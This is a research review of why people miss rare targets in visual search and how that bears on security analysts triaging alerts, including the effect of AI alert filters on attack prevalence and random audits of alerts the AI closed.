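Searching through empty images is dull, and people's minds wander when they are bored. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, asked how much of the low-prevalence effect mind wandering could explain. They recruited 71 volunteers online and kept the data of 60 who worked at a plausible pace. Each searched 1,420 displays of 16 letter shapes for a T of a particular colour. The T appeared on 10% of displays for 27 people and on 50% for the other 33.

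After one in four displays, the program asked participants whether they had just been thinking about the search or something else. They got no feedback on their searches, because those who learned they had missed a target might blame a wandering mind. As usual, people missed more rare targets than common ones. They also missed more targets when they reported that their minds had wandered, and mind wandering reduced their accuracy more when targets were rare.

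To separate the causes, Dewis and colleagues compared six statistical models of the answers. Some allowed prevalence to affect accuracy directly, some allowed it to act only through mind wandering, and some left out one factor or both. For displays that contained a target, the best model included mind wandering and left out prevalence. Its Bayes factors, which measure how much better one model accounts for the data than another, were 8 to 10 against the three models that contained both factors and more than 1,000 against either model without mind wandering.

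Although this would, taken literally, mean that prevalence has no effect of its own, Dewis and colleagues concluded that rarity causes misses both by making minds wander and, to some extent, directly. In the model with every factor, the direct effect of prevalence was still clearly above zero. A second measure, which estimates how well each model would predict new data, could not clearly separate the four models that included mind wandering. The researchers suspect they underestimated wandering, since being asked about it every few displays probably pulled people back to the task.

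The researchers also did not manipulate mind wandering, so they had to infer the cause from an association. Participants reported more mind wandering at low prevalence on displays that held a target, but there was no clear difference on empty ones. Since the order was random, people's state of mind before a display came up could not depend on whether it held a target. But they answered the question after searching, and people who felt they had just made a mistake may have been more willing to say their minds had wandered. People do sometimes sense these errors, since Fleck and Mitroff's participants slowed down after misses that nobody had pointed out to them.

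Mind wandering also affects search differently than rarity does. In this experiment it came with more false alarms and slower "no" answers, while rarity usually brings fewer false alarms and faster "no" answers. Distracted searchers do worse both when a target is present and when it is absent, so their sensitivity is lower, but Caruso and colleagues found no reliable drop in sensitivity across 62 comparisons. Mind wandering probably adds to the misses, but it is unlikely to be the main cause.

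If attention fades with boredom, performance should fade over a shift. Many watchkeeping studies have found a decline within the first 30 minutes, and European rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray images before a break of at least ten. The data on screeners are mixed. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss group that studies airport screening, reports a test with screeners in connection with Oslo Airport. One group judged simulated cabin baggage for an hour without a break, and another did so in three 20-minute sessions with breaks. Hit rates stayed level in both groups, and the group without breaks reported only slightly more stress, 1.7 against 1.4 on a five-point scale.

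Results from real checkpoints were less reassuring. According to CASRA, Meuter and Lacherez (2016) analysed how working screeners responded to threat images that software had projected into real bags. When workload was high, the hit rate began to fall after ten minutes, at first by 2% and then faster. The Oslo screeners knew they were being tested, and they worked in a quiet room on a single occasion. Checkpoint data are closer to ordinary work, but hours with heavy workload may differ from others in ways besides how long people have been at the screen. An hour is also short compared with an analyst's shift.

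### Feedback and the shifting idea of a target

The road-hazard experiments suggested that the low-prevalence effect depends on feedback, and the wider literature supports this. In the analysis by Caruso and colleagues, the criterion shift was nearly one standard deviation larger in experiments where people learned after every trial whether they were right than in experiments without feedback. The estimate is imprecise (confidence interval 0.08 to 1.86). Summary feedback at the end of each block made no detectable difference, but all six comparisons behind that result came from a single publication.

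Caruso and colleagues attribute the result to the content of the feedback. At 2% prevalence, a careful searcher is told "correct, nothing there" almost every time, which teaches them that targets are rare and that "no" is the safe answer. False feedback can have the opposite effect. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) exaggerated how many cancers participants had missed in mammograms, and the participants became too ready to report cancer.

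Without feedback, people may widen their idea of the target instead. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) asked people to sort items one at a time, such as coloured dots, faces that might look threatening, and proposals for experiments that might be unethical. As one category became rarer, people began to include borderline cases they would have left out before. The researchers called this prevalence-induced concept change. Using such tasks, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found that feedback made people stricter about the rare category, while people without it became looser. One explanation is that people who keep answering "no" and never hear whether they are right start to doubt their idea of the target.

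Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found a similar split in visual search. With feedback after every display, 106 people missed more targets at 20% prevalence than at 80% and stopped searching empty displays sooner. Without feedback, 98 others showed no reliable change in misses but raised more false alarms at 20%. A prevalence of 20% is high for a SOC, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the change than for its size.

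The loosening does not always appear in more realistic tasks. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which novices and experts looked for blast cells, immature blood cells that can be a sign of leukaemia. Both groups became stricter at low prevalence when they had feedback, and neither changed significantly without it. The drivers who judged road hazards showed the same pattern. The blast cell experiment is also some evidence that professional experience does not remove the influence of feedback.

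The low-prevalence effect also occurs without feedback. Fleck and Mitroff gave none, and their participants without the correction key still missed 31% of the rarest targets. But they announced the prevalence before each set of 200 displays, which gave participants some of the information that feedback would have provided. People also missed more targets at low prevalence in the drifting-letters and mind-wandering experiments, which gave no feedback either. This suggests that people need some way to learn that targets are rare, and that feedback on every answer is the fastest way.

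People trust their own experience over what they are told. Tai, Grange and Honey (2026), in *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, put 48 students in a simulated burning building and had them remove explosive cylinders from among 25 similar ones. Some trained with an average of two explosive cylinders and others with six. The researchers then told them truthfully whether the number would go up, go down or stay about the same. Students who moved to a building with fewer explosives than in training removed more harmless cylinders than students whose conditions had not changed, even though they had been warned.

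The reverse error did not appear, because students missed few explosives in any condition. The study therefore supports only half of the prediction, that a habit of finding many targets persists after they become scarce. If habits formed on scarce targets last as long, a warning of an attack campaign may not immediately make analysts more willing to flag alerts. The students trained for only a few trials, while an analyst may have had years of nearly empty queues.

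### What analysts learn about their decisions

Analysts seldom learn whether a closed alert was an attack, so they lack the steady feedback that produced the largest shifts in the laboratory. Caruso and colleagues warn that experiments with feedback on every trial may overstate the effect in workplaces where people get little feedback. If so, analysts should be less prone to a stricter criterion than drivers who got feedback on every answer, and they might even start escalating too many alerts.

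But the feedback that analysts do get, mostly on false alarms, could still make them stricter. For example, an analyst with d′ = 2 and c = 0 might judge 50 alerts a day, of which one in a thousand is a real attack. In 125 working days, the analyst would see 6,250 alerts, catch about five attacks and miss one. The analyst would also escalate about 990 harmless alerts, and colleagues could tell the analyst about every one of them.

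If the analyst responds to those reports by raising c to 0.8, false alarms drop to about 220 and missed attacks rise from one to between two and three. The team can see that the analyst now escalates fewer harmless alerts, but will notice the additional misses only if one of the attacks does enough damage for someone to trace it back to the closed alert.

Hearing mostly about false alarms would make an analyst less willing to call an alert an attack, while never getting feedback on closed alerts would make the analyst more willing. It is unclear from the laboratory results which effect is stronger.

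## Whether the effect appears in security work

Fewer than ten experiments seem to have varied how rare attacks are in a security task, mostly with students or volunteers. Some found that people miss more attacks when attacks are rare, and others found no clear difference. Most evidence for the effect comes from image searches, which differ from alert triage, so some of its causes may matter less in a SOC and others more.

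### How triage differs from searching an image

A baggage screener has all the evidence on the screen, but an alert gives a security analyst only a few fields, such as an account name and the rule that fired, and the analyst has to look up the rest in other systems. Checking an email that an employee has reported as suspicious also takes several steps. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) gave professional analysts a folder for each email with a screenshot, the message's source text, a list of its links and pictures of the linked pages. Analysts without AI help took about 57 seconds per email, while the people who searched for tools among toys took under three seconds per display.

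The criterion should carry over to alert review most easily, because people must decide how much evidence is enough whether they are looking for a shape or checking a login record. Early quitting should carry over too, but hasty "no" answers should matter only where analysts close alerts quickly.

Rarity may lower analysts' sensitivity as well as raise their criterion, because they have to learn what an attack looks like in a particular organisation's records, and rare attacks provide few examples. This problem hardly arises in a letter search, where everyone knows what a T looks like before the experiment starts.

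One attack can set off many alerts, which gives analysts several chances to catch it. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) describes a test dataset in which one type of alert, for web server errors, made up 31% of all alerts. All of them came from an attack, and they arrived in two bursts within two minutes. The chances of recognising each alert are not independent, since an analyst who blames the first web server error on a broken link will probably close the next four for the same reason. If the chances were independent and each were 50%, analysts would miss an attack with five alerts only 3% of the time.

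A radiologist's "no" applies to one image, but a security team that judges an alert harmless can also narrow the detection rule to stop it firing on similar activity. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) points out that triage acts on the alerts a rule produces, while narrowing changes the rule permanently. One wrong judgement can therefore hide later attacks of the same kind from everyone.

### Rare attacks in an inbox

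In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had people do simulated clerical work with emails that contained sensitive personal information. Each participant handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy fell logarithmically as attacks became rarer, as Mitroff and Biggs found in the phone game.

The experiment had only 33 participants, all students, according to *Phishing psychology* (2019), a blog post by the security company Kaspersky. Each participant in the 1% group received three attacks. If the three groups were equal in size, the 11 students in that group received 33 attacks in total, so a few lucky or careless decisions could have changed the result considerably. The experiment also tested only three prevalences, too few to distinguish a logarithmic curve from other curves that get steeper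 as attacks become rarer.

Sawyer and Hancock concluded from this that as automatic defences stop more attacks, people become more likely to fall for those that remain, which they called a "prevalence paradox". The defences can still reduce the total number of missed attacks. Someone who misses 10% of 60 attacks lets six through, while someone who receives only three attacks can miss three at most.

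Security analysts, unlike radiologists, face opponents who might lower prevalence on purpose. Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2016), in *Cyber Vigilance*, described a "prevalence denial attack", which means flooding a network with harmless traffic built to trigger alerts. Analysts would dismiss these alerts easily, but real attacks would make up a smaller share of the queue.

Later studies of phishing, the use of fraudulent emails to trick people into giving away passwords or other private information, gave mixed results. Wei's (2023) master's thesis, *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, tried to reproduce the effect with real emails and a larger set of them. Phishing made up 1%, 3%, 5% or 20% of the emails, depending on the group. Miss rate, sensitivity and criterion did not differ significantly between the groups. Wei's participants only had to identify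 phishing, whereas Sawyer and Hancock's also had clerical work to do, which may have left them with less attention for attacks.

Sarno and Neider (2021), in *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, found that low prevalence can reduce sensitivity. According to *Within-Email Visual Emphasis and Phishing Detection Accuracy*, 54 people in this experiment each judged 100 emails, of which 5, 25 or 50 were phishing. Phishing detection was close to guessing in all three of Sarno and Neider's experiments. The lower sensitivity fits the idea that people learn less about attacks when they see few of them, but rarity can't make performance much worse when people can barely do the task at all.

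In *Cognitive elements of learning and discriminability in anti-phishing training*, Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) trained people on sets of emails with 25%, 50% or 75% phishing, and tested them before and after on sets with 20%. The share of phishing in training affected how readily people called later emails phishing. Detailed feedback during training improved their sensitivity more than hearing only whether they were right.

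### Rare attacks among network alerts

Layman and Roden's *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) reports the experiment closest to triage in a SOC. They recruited 52 people through university mailing lists, an IT security office and two computer security courses, and analysed the answers of 51. Participants played a junior analyst who had to escalate or dismiss "impossible travel" alerts, in which one account logs in from two distant cities within a few hours. Each alert listed the cities, the numbers of successful and failed logins, the type of internet provider, the time between logins and the likelihood that the user had a virtual private network, which can make them appear to be elsewhere. A playbook explained how to weigh these details.

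One group judged 50 alerts that included 25 attacks, a prevalence of 50%, and the other judged 50 that included seven, or 14%. Nobody told the participants the prevalence or whether their answers were right.

| | 50% prevalence | 14% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, average | 78% | 69% |
| Hit rate, median | 83% | 86% |
| Escalated alerts that were attacks, median | 80% | 33% |
| Time for the whole task, median | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

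Layman and Roden found no significant difference in hit rates between the groups. They concluded that the group with fewer attacks was worse at avoiding false alarms, since only a third of its escalations were correct. But that share falls as attacks become rarer, even if people judge alerts the same way. The published averages imply a false alarm rate of about 28% in the group with more attacks and 23% in the group with fewer. If the group with fewer attacks, at 14% prevalence, had matched the other group's hit and false alarm rates, about 31% of its escalations would have been attacks, which is almost exactly the observed share.

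If anything, the group with fewer attacks was slightly stricter. Its average hit rate and false alarm rate were both lower, and its c works out at about 0.1, against −0.1 for the other group. The nine-point difference in average hit rate has a margin of error of roughly 12 points either way, so the data are compatible both with no effect and with one as large as the 18 points that Peltier and Becker found in letter search.

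The group with fewer attacks took about 40% longer, even though people who search images usually give up sooner when targets are rare. Layman and Roden suggest that these participants saw too few attacks to learn quickly what one looked like, so they had to reason about more of the doubtful cases. One participant reported finding only a few alerts that clearly deserved escalation but escalating many more to avoid missing a threat. The scenario made this easy, because a senior analyst would check whatever the participant escalated.

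Dutt, Ahn and colleagues (2012), in *Modeling the Effects of Base-rates on Cyber Threat Detection Performance*, examined what people learn from seeing few attacks. They showed 38 people lists of network events, some with an alert attached, and asked which were threats. An event was a threat if a user outside the company had started it and it had set off an alert, but participants had to discover this rule themselves. For ten rounds of 25 events, 20 people saw three threats per round (12%) and the other 18 saw 13 (52%). Everyone then took the same test, with eight threats among 25 events (32%).

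People who had trained with few threats found 37% of the threats in the test, with a false alarm rate of 4%. Those who had trained with many found 81%, with a false alarm rate of 8%. These rates give a c of about 1.0 and a d′ of about 1.4 for the first group, and a c of about 0.3 and a d′ of about 2.3 for the second. The first group was both less willing to call an event a threat and worse at telling threats from harmless events. Their written explanations suggest this was because they often relied on whether the word "malicious" appeared in an event, which was a poor guide, and overlooked the alerts, which were half of the rule.

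A shortage of examples explains much of this gap. The first group had seen 30 threats before the test and the second had seen 130, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of rarity from the effect of practice. An analyst who has learned to recognise attacks elsewhere would not start with the same shortage. Dutt and colleagues also give hit rates for a prevalence of 4%, but these are predictions from a statistical model, and no participant faced that condition.

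Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues used a task closer to watchkeeping. Their 24 volunteers, from an American Air Force base and the surrounding area, watched internet addresses and port numbers scroll down a screen for 40 minutes. They had to press a key within three seconds when a new entry matched one already on display. The screen updated 8 or 16 times a minute, and 5% or 20% of the updates contained a match.

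The volunteers caught 72% of the matches at 5% prevalence and 83% at 20%. Nearly all of this gap came from the faster display, where the hit rates were 56% and 77%. On the slower display, they were about 89% at both prevalences. This suggests that time pressure worsens the low-prevalence effect, which matters for SOCs that receive more alerts than they can read. But the result is fragile because each of the four conditions had only six people, and the test for whether speed changed the effect of prevalence narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). The task also differed from most alert review, since few analysts have to respond within three seconds and, as the researchers acknowledge, a program could have found the matches without human help.

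### One attack in a thousand

Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, an American national security laboratory, tried to test target prevalence below 1%. Speed, Wheeler and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Human Performance*, had people look for a perfect letter T among imperfect ones in 1,000 displays, which took about two hours. Depending on their group, participants saw 500, 100, 10 or 1 of these targets. The last display always contained a target, so participants in the one-target group saw theirs after 999 displays without a target.

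Detection followed the expected pattern across the four groups, but the results on the last display surprised the researchers. Each person in the rarest condition, with a prevalence of 0.1%, provides only one hit or miss, so estimating a miss rate of around 50% to within ten points would take about 100 people and 200 hours of their time. With only one target, the researchers also could not calculate d′ and c for this condition.

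A second experiment used the same numbers of targets with alarms at a simulated secure facility. Participants watched short videos of what had set off a perimeter sensor, usually an animal or the weather and occasionally an attacker. Speed and colleagues wanted to test security professionals but could recruit only from Sandia's general staff. The attackers were too easy to spot, so the experiment provides little evidence about misses. Participants' criterion still seemed to shift with prevalence in the expected direction. When attacks are rare, people may become more reluctant to report them before they miss any, but the results cover only 12 people across four conditions, too few to establish that.

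### Why the results disagree

| Study | Task | Prevalences | When attacks were rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sawyer and Hancock | Clerical email | 1%, 5%, 20% | Attacks succeeded more often at 1% |
| Wei | Finding phishing | 1%, 3%, 5%, 20% | No significant difference |
| Sarno and Neider | Sorting emails | 5%, 25%, 50% | Lower sensitivity |
| Layman and Roden | Login alerts | 14%, 50% | No significant difference in hits |
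| Dutt and colleagues | Network events | 12%, 52% in training | Hit rate 37% against 81% in the same later test |
| Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues | Scrolling addresses | 5%, 20% | Hit rate 72% against 83% |

Layman and Roden suggest that people miss clearly more attacks only when attacks are very rare, since Sawyer and Hancock saw the effect at 1% prevalence and Layman and Roden's own lowest prevalence was 14%. That can't be the whole explanation, because Wei tested prevalence as low as 1% and found no significant effect, while people in the letter searches already missed more targets at 10%.

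Feedback probably matters more. Layman and Roden gave their participants none, which makes their design the closest to an analyst's situation in this respect. A lack of feedback weakened or removed the effect in several of the experiments on road hazards and visual search. Dutt and colleagues told participants after each round how many threats they had caught and missed and how many false alarms they had raised, and found the largest gap of all. Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues gave feedback only during 15 minutes of practice, but that may have been enough to teach people how often a match would appear.

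The small number of attacks each person saw may explain much of the remaining disagreement. At the lowest prevalence, participants saw three attacks in Sawyer and Hancock's experiment, five in Sarno and Neider's and seven in Layman and Roden's. Experiments with so few attacks will often miss a real effect, and those that find one will tend to exaggerate it. Neither Wei's null result nor Sawyer and Hancock's positive one can settle the question alone.

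Professional experience might protect analysts, since they already know what many attacks look like, but it did not protect the radiologists who read mammograms. The security experiments can't settle this, because none of them tested professional analysts at different prevalences.

### Professional analysts

Bono's 2025 trial at Microsoft is the best evidence on how often professionals miss attacks in a realistic queue. It mainly tested an AI agent, but a control group of 52 external security analysts worked without one. Each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious, of which five (20%) were malicious.

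The control group caught 79% of the malicious emails and wrongly flagged about 35% of the harmless ones. This gives a d′ of about 1.2 and a c of about −0.2, which is a slight lean towards calling an email malicious. The scoring encouraged this by giving four points for correctly identifying a malicious email and one for a harmless one. If a missed attack loses four times as many points as a false alarm, a criterion of 0 earns the most points at 20% prevalence, so the analysts flagged emails slightly more readily than would have maximised their bonuses.

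Prevalence stayed the same for everyone, so the trial cannot show whether rarity changed the analysts' behaviour. A queue of 25 emails is also too short to reproduce the experience of closing hundreds of harmless items in a row. Bono nevertheless uses the results to project analysts' performance at other prevalences, assuming that their speed and accuracy on each kind of email would stay the same. If the low-prevalence effect applies to these analysts, the projections overstate the share of attacks that they would catch unaided when attacks are rarer.

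In the trial, 11 of the 93 reported emails that Bono drew at random from live operations were malicious, or 12%. That is more than a thousand times the share of successful attacks among the Illinois centre's network alerts. Analysts who handle reported emails therefore work at a prevalence that laboratories have tested many times, at least where employees report emails as they do at Microsoft. Results from this kind of queue may not apply to network alerts.

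*SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that investigate security incidents, gives more general figures for comparison. It reports that Tier 2 analysts working under time pressure with incomplete information have a hit rate of 85–90% and correctly reject 70–80% of harmless alerts. The only source given is "SOC operational data". If accurate, these ranges imply a c between about −0.1 and −0.4, again a slight leaning towards "attack". However, Tier 2 analysts mostly see alerts that a colleague has already judged suspicious, so attacks should be more common in their queue than in Tier 1's. A hit rate from live work will also be too high if the team never learns about some of the attacks it missed.

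No published study appears to measure professional analysts' miss rate in a live queue at a known prevalence. There also seems to be no published SOC equivalent of the mammography study, in which professionals judged the same cases at two prevalences. Recent proposals concentrate on AI assistance. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of SOC practitioners' views on language models, suggests that researchers compare senior and junior analysts triaging alerts under time pressure, with and without a model's help. That experiment would test whether analysts rely too much on the model, but it would also need to vary prevalence to detect an effect of rarity.

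## What an AI filter does to the prevalence of attacks

Some security teams use an AI filter to judge alerts before any analyst sees them. The filter closes the alerts that appear harmless and escalates the rest. Analysts then review the escalated alerts but not most of the closed ones. Filtering, as Ndichu and colleagues define it, does not change the detection rules.

Attacks can be many times more common or rarer in the queue analysts review than in the raw alert stream, depending on which alerts the filter passes on.

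### A day of 10,000 alerts

Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which 10 are attacks, a prevalence of 0.1%. Its filter escalates 97% of the attacks and 5% of the harmless alerts.

| | Alerts a day | Attacks among them | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alerts | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Escalated queue | 509 | 9.7 | 1.9% |
| Closed pile | 9,491 | 0.3 | 0.003% |
| Escalated queue if the AI contains nine attacks itself | 500 | 0.7 | 0.14% |
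| Random 5% of the closed pile | 475 | 0.015 | 0.003% |

The fractions are daily averages, so the 0.3 attacks in the closed pile amount to about two a week.

The odds of an attack in the escalated queue equal the odds in the raw stream multiplied by the filter's hit rate and divided by its false alarm rate. With a hit rate of 97% and a false alarm rate of 5%, the odds rise by a factor of 19.4, so attacks become about nineteen times as common. In the closed pile, the odds fall to about a thirtieth of their raw value, because the filter closes 3% of attacks and 95% of harmless alerts. The false alarm rate affects prevalence in the analysts' queue much more than the last few points of the hit rate do. Halving the false alarm rate to 2.5% would raise prevalence to 3.7%, while a perfect hit rate would raise it only to 2.0%.

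A prevalence of 1.9% is still low. In the laboratory, drivers with full feedback missed more than half of road hazards at 1% prevalence. An analyst with d′ = 2 and c = 0 would miss about 1.6 of the 9.7 escalated attacks each day, and one whose criterion had drifted to c = 0.8 would miss about 4.1. The filter misses only 0.3 attacks a day, so most missed attacks would be ones the AI had flagged and a person had then closed.

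The filter is still a large improvement for a team that can read only 509 alerts a day. Without it, a random sample of that size would include one attack every two days. But the estimate of human misses is probably too low, because the filter has removed the harmless alerts that are easiest to recognise. The remaining ones look more like attacks, so analysts' d′ should be lower in this queue than in the raw stream.

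*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models the same loss at the second review. In the model, an AI detector catches 98.4% of attacks, and analysts recognise 90% of the attacks they review. If analysts review only 12% of the alerts and the rest apparently go straight to a response, the SOC acts on 97.1% of attacks. If analysts review all the alerts, this falls to 88.5%, while the false alarm rate drops from 12.6% to 0.7%. The 90% is assumed and stays the same at every prevalence. If people miss more attacks when attacks are rare, a full review would lose more than the model predicts.

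An AI system may also be allowed to contain attacks itself, for example by disconnecting a computer. If it contains nine of the ten attacks and passes on the other alerts it finds suspicious, analysts still have 500 alerts a day to read, only 0.7 of which are attacks. Prevalence falls from 1.9% to 0.14%, the "prevalence paradox" that Sawyer and Hancock described. The analysts' miss rate may well rise, and they would see about five attacks a week to learn from, down from 68. Even if they missed every one, 0.7 attacks a day would get past them, compared with the 4.1 that the stricter analyst misses when the AI contains nothing.

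A poor filter can make attacks rarer among the alerts people review. *CT0* (2026) tested a security model on 1.59 million recorded alerts in 47,064 groups, of which 1,621 (3.4%) were connected with attacks. When the model selected a quarter of the groups for review, it kept only 6.0% of the attack groups, while random selection would have kept about 25%. The published counts imply that prevalence was about 0.8% among the selected groups and 4.3% among the rest, so reviewers would have found attacks less often than in the unfiltered alerts. The model had little information, since it saw only the type of alert and a rough count, but ranking the groups by number of alerts alone kept 42.4% of the attack groups.

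### How well AI systems triage alerts

Recent tests differ widely on what an AI filter would pass to analysts. *SIR-Bench* reports on an agent that Amazon Web Services built and tested itself. The researchers replayed variations of 129 patterns from past security incidents in cloud environments to produce 794 cases. The agent caught 97.1% of the attacks and correctly closed 73.4% of the harmless cases. Attacks made up 60% of the cases, far more than in any real queue.

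Among harmless cases, the agent did worst on alerts about malicious files, closing only 48% correctly. It had to judge these alerts from cloud audit logs, which do not record what runs inside a server. The results for the four alert types average about 69%, so the overall figure of 73.4% may be slightly too high.

Tsegai and colleagues tested AI triage at a lower prevalence. Their benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, replays recorded activity from a company-like network through a SIEM. An AI system receives one alert at a time, searches the surrounding records and decides whether to escalate it. The main test had 1,247 alerts from a four-day attack scenario, of which 225 (18%) were related to the attack.

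The researchers first tried five common ways of organising an AI model's investigation, all using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The best, a single pass with a few searches, missed 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70.2%. Having the model review its own answer made the results worse. In one method, the review corrected 25 wrong decisions but changed 132 correct ones to wrong.

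AIDA divides the work between several AI agents. One investigates and proposes a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides, requiring stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and raised false alarms on 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones. In a second scenario with 337 alerts and a prevalence of 5.9%, it missed one attack alert and raised two false alarms.

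The next table applies these rates to the example of 10,000 alerts with ten attacks.

| System tested | Prevalence in the test | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Escalated alerts a day | Prevalence among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's agent, *SIR-Bench* | 60% | 97.1% | 26.6% | 2,667 | 0.36% |
| Single pass, Tsegai and colleagues | 18% | 59.6% | about 0.1% | 16 | 38% |
| AIDA, first scenario | 18% | 96.9% | 1.2% | 127 | 7.6% |
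| AIDA, second scenario | 5.9% | 95.0% | 0.6% | 73 | 13% |

Analysts behind the single-pass filter would have the easiest queue, because almost one in three alerts they opened would be an attack. Yet the filter would close four of the ten attacks each day. A high proportion of attacks in the queue is therefore no evidence that a filter works well, and it might even make analysts trust a filter that misses many attacks.

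Signal detection theory supports a similar interpretation. Like people looking for rare targets, the ordinary AI methods required too much evidence to label something an attack. The single pass had a criterion (c) of about 1.4, while AIDA had a c of about 0.2 and higher sensitivity (d′). These figures are rough because they depend on very few false alarms, apparently only one for the single pass.

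AIDA's results probably overstate its ability. In the first scenario, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules about web server errors, and no harmless alert came from either. A filter that escalated everything from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. AIDA missed four of the five attack alerts from rarer stages of the intrusion, although five is too few to support a conclusion. The researchers also adjusted its instructions using 170 other alerts from the same scenario. When they ran AIDA with five freely downloadable models on 300 of the alerts, the hit rate ranged from 9% to 100%, so the choice of model mattered as much as the method.

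AI systems' rates in these tests might carry over to a real SOC's prevalence better than people's would, because an AI system that starts afresh with each alert cannot get used to a long run of harmless ones. But its false alarm rate also depends on what the harmless alerts are like, and 96% of those in AIDA's first scenario came from three rules.

CORTEX, which Wei and colleagues tested on investigations from working SOCs, is harder to place in the table. Its false positive rate was 14.2%, against 24.9% and 29.8% for single AI agents. The definition suggests that the rate concerns alerts the systems judged harmless, which would make it a measure of wrong closures, but the researchers discuss it as a measure of false alarms. They do not report how many attacks CORTEX caught. They also describe AACT, an earlier system that learns to close alerts by imitating analysts. A filter trained this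 way could inherit the low-prevalence effect, since any attack that an analyst wrongly closed would be labeled harmless in its training data.

### What Intezer's 1% counts

Companies that run AI filters for customers have data from live systems, but outsiders can't check their figures. Intezer, which sells an AI service for SOCs, escalated 3.81% of alerts to customers' staff in 2024, according to its chief executive, Tevet, in *Quality Assurance in Intezer’s Autonomous SOC*. The Hacker News' *One Missed Threat Per Week* (2026) reports that the share was under 2% in a later set of 25 million alerts and that 98% of the system's verdicts were accurate. That accuracy figure is little help in judging how many attacks the system misses, since closing all 10,000 alerts in the example would be 99.9% accurate but miss every attack.

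Accounts of Intezer's most prominent figure, 1%, disagree. Schonberg (2026), in *Alert fatigue is costing you*, presents the company's 2026 report on its behalf and defines the figure as a share of confirmed incidents. Nearly 1% of these began as alerts that the detection software had labelled low-severity or informational. Schonberg says this means about 50 real threats a year for an organisation with 450,000 alerts. The Hacker News starts from the same definition but then takes 1% of the 450,000 alerts and gets 54 instead of 4,500.

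Schonberg's numbers are consistent if the organisation has about 5,000 confirmed incidents a year, or 1.1% of its alerts. The matching figure for endpoints is less clear. According to one passage, nearly 2% of endpoint incidents began as low-severity alerts, but according to another, 1.9% of low-severity endpoint alerts were real incidents. The second is a different quantity and more worrying, because it would be the prevalence of real incidents among alerts that many teams never read.

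If 1.1% of alerts are incidents and the system escalates under 2%, more than half of the escalated alerts could be real incidents, and analysts would hardly face a low-prevalence problem. This estimate depends on Intezer's own judgement of what counts as an incident, and on the system escalating all of them. The queues may also vary a lot. In Intezer's *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026), which covers alerts connected with AI tools, the system closed 81.7% automatically and escalated 5.4%. One detection at one customer, triggered by a developer's coding agent doing ordinary work, accounted for 55% of the alerts with a "critical" verdict.

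### Random audits of the closed pile

People can learn what the filter misses only by reading closed alerts. Random sampling is the fairest way to choose them because every closed alert has the same chance of selection, regardless of how the filter rated it.

At the security provider InfoGuard, software selects AI-assisted cases at random each week, and analysts check them against a fixed list. Bortoluzzi (2026) explains in *AI Analyses in the SOC* that the method follows ISO 2859-1, a standard that factories use to accept or reject batches of goods from a sample. The company groups similar cases into batches and sorts errors into three classes. The most serious class, which includes missed serious incidents, has a very low tolerated error rate. Checks become stricter after bad batches and lighter after a run of good ones. According to Tevet, Intezer's analysts review a random 5% of all alerts,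 including those the system escalated.

In the example, auditing 5% of the closed pile means reviewing 475 alerts a day. At the 57 seconds that professional analysts needed for a suspicious email in Bono's trial, this would take one person seven and a half hours. The sample would contain a missed attack once every 67 days, and an auditor who recognised half of these attacks would find one about every 133 days.

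This makes a clean audit weak evidence that the filter misses few attacks. If auditors find nothing in 30 days, the team can be 95% confident only that the filter wrongly closes fewer than about two attacks a day, or a fifth of all attacks. If the auditors recognise only half of the attacks they review, that limit doubles to four a day. To have a 95% chance of finding even one missed attack, the team would need to audit about 95,000 closed alerts, which would take 200 days.

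Checking less after good batches is risky for the same reason. The filter in the example would have a clean week 90% of the time, and one that closed a tenth of all attacks would still have one 70% of the time. Acceptance sampling works better for frequent errors, such as poorly explained verdicts or skipped steps, which Bortoluzzi lists among the things InfoGuard checks.

Tevet gives a margin of error below two percentage points for Intezer's measurements, which may be good enough for overall accuracy. But if the filter in the example began closing all ten attacks, its accuracy would fall by only about 0.1 points, and a margin of two points would hide that drop.

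Auditors can improve their odds by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. InfoGuard selects critical cases far more often than others. This helps if severity labels are reliable, but Schonberg argues that real compromises are found among alerts with low labels. In the investigations that Tsegai and colleagues recorded, the AI methods often treated an empty search as a sign that nothing was wrong. One method closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, and 30.3% when at least one search returned something. Across all five methods, attacks made up about 18% of the alerts closed after entirely empty searches and about 9% of the other closed alerts. A team could therefore start with the alerts closed after entirely empty searches, where auditors would find about twice as many missed attacks per alert read.

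A second AI filter could also reread the whole closed pile. Together, the five methods caught 199 of the 225 attack alerts, counting any alert that at least one of them escalated, while the best single method caught only 134. But by the same count, they escalated 143 of the 1,022 harmless alerts. At that rate, the 10,000 alerts in the example would yield about 1,400 false alarms a day, so people would need a way to choose which disagreements between the filters to review.

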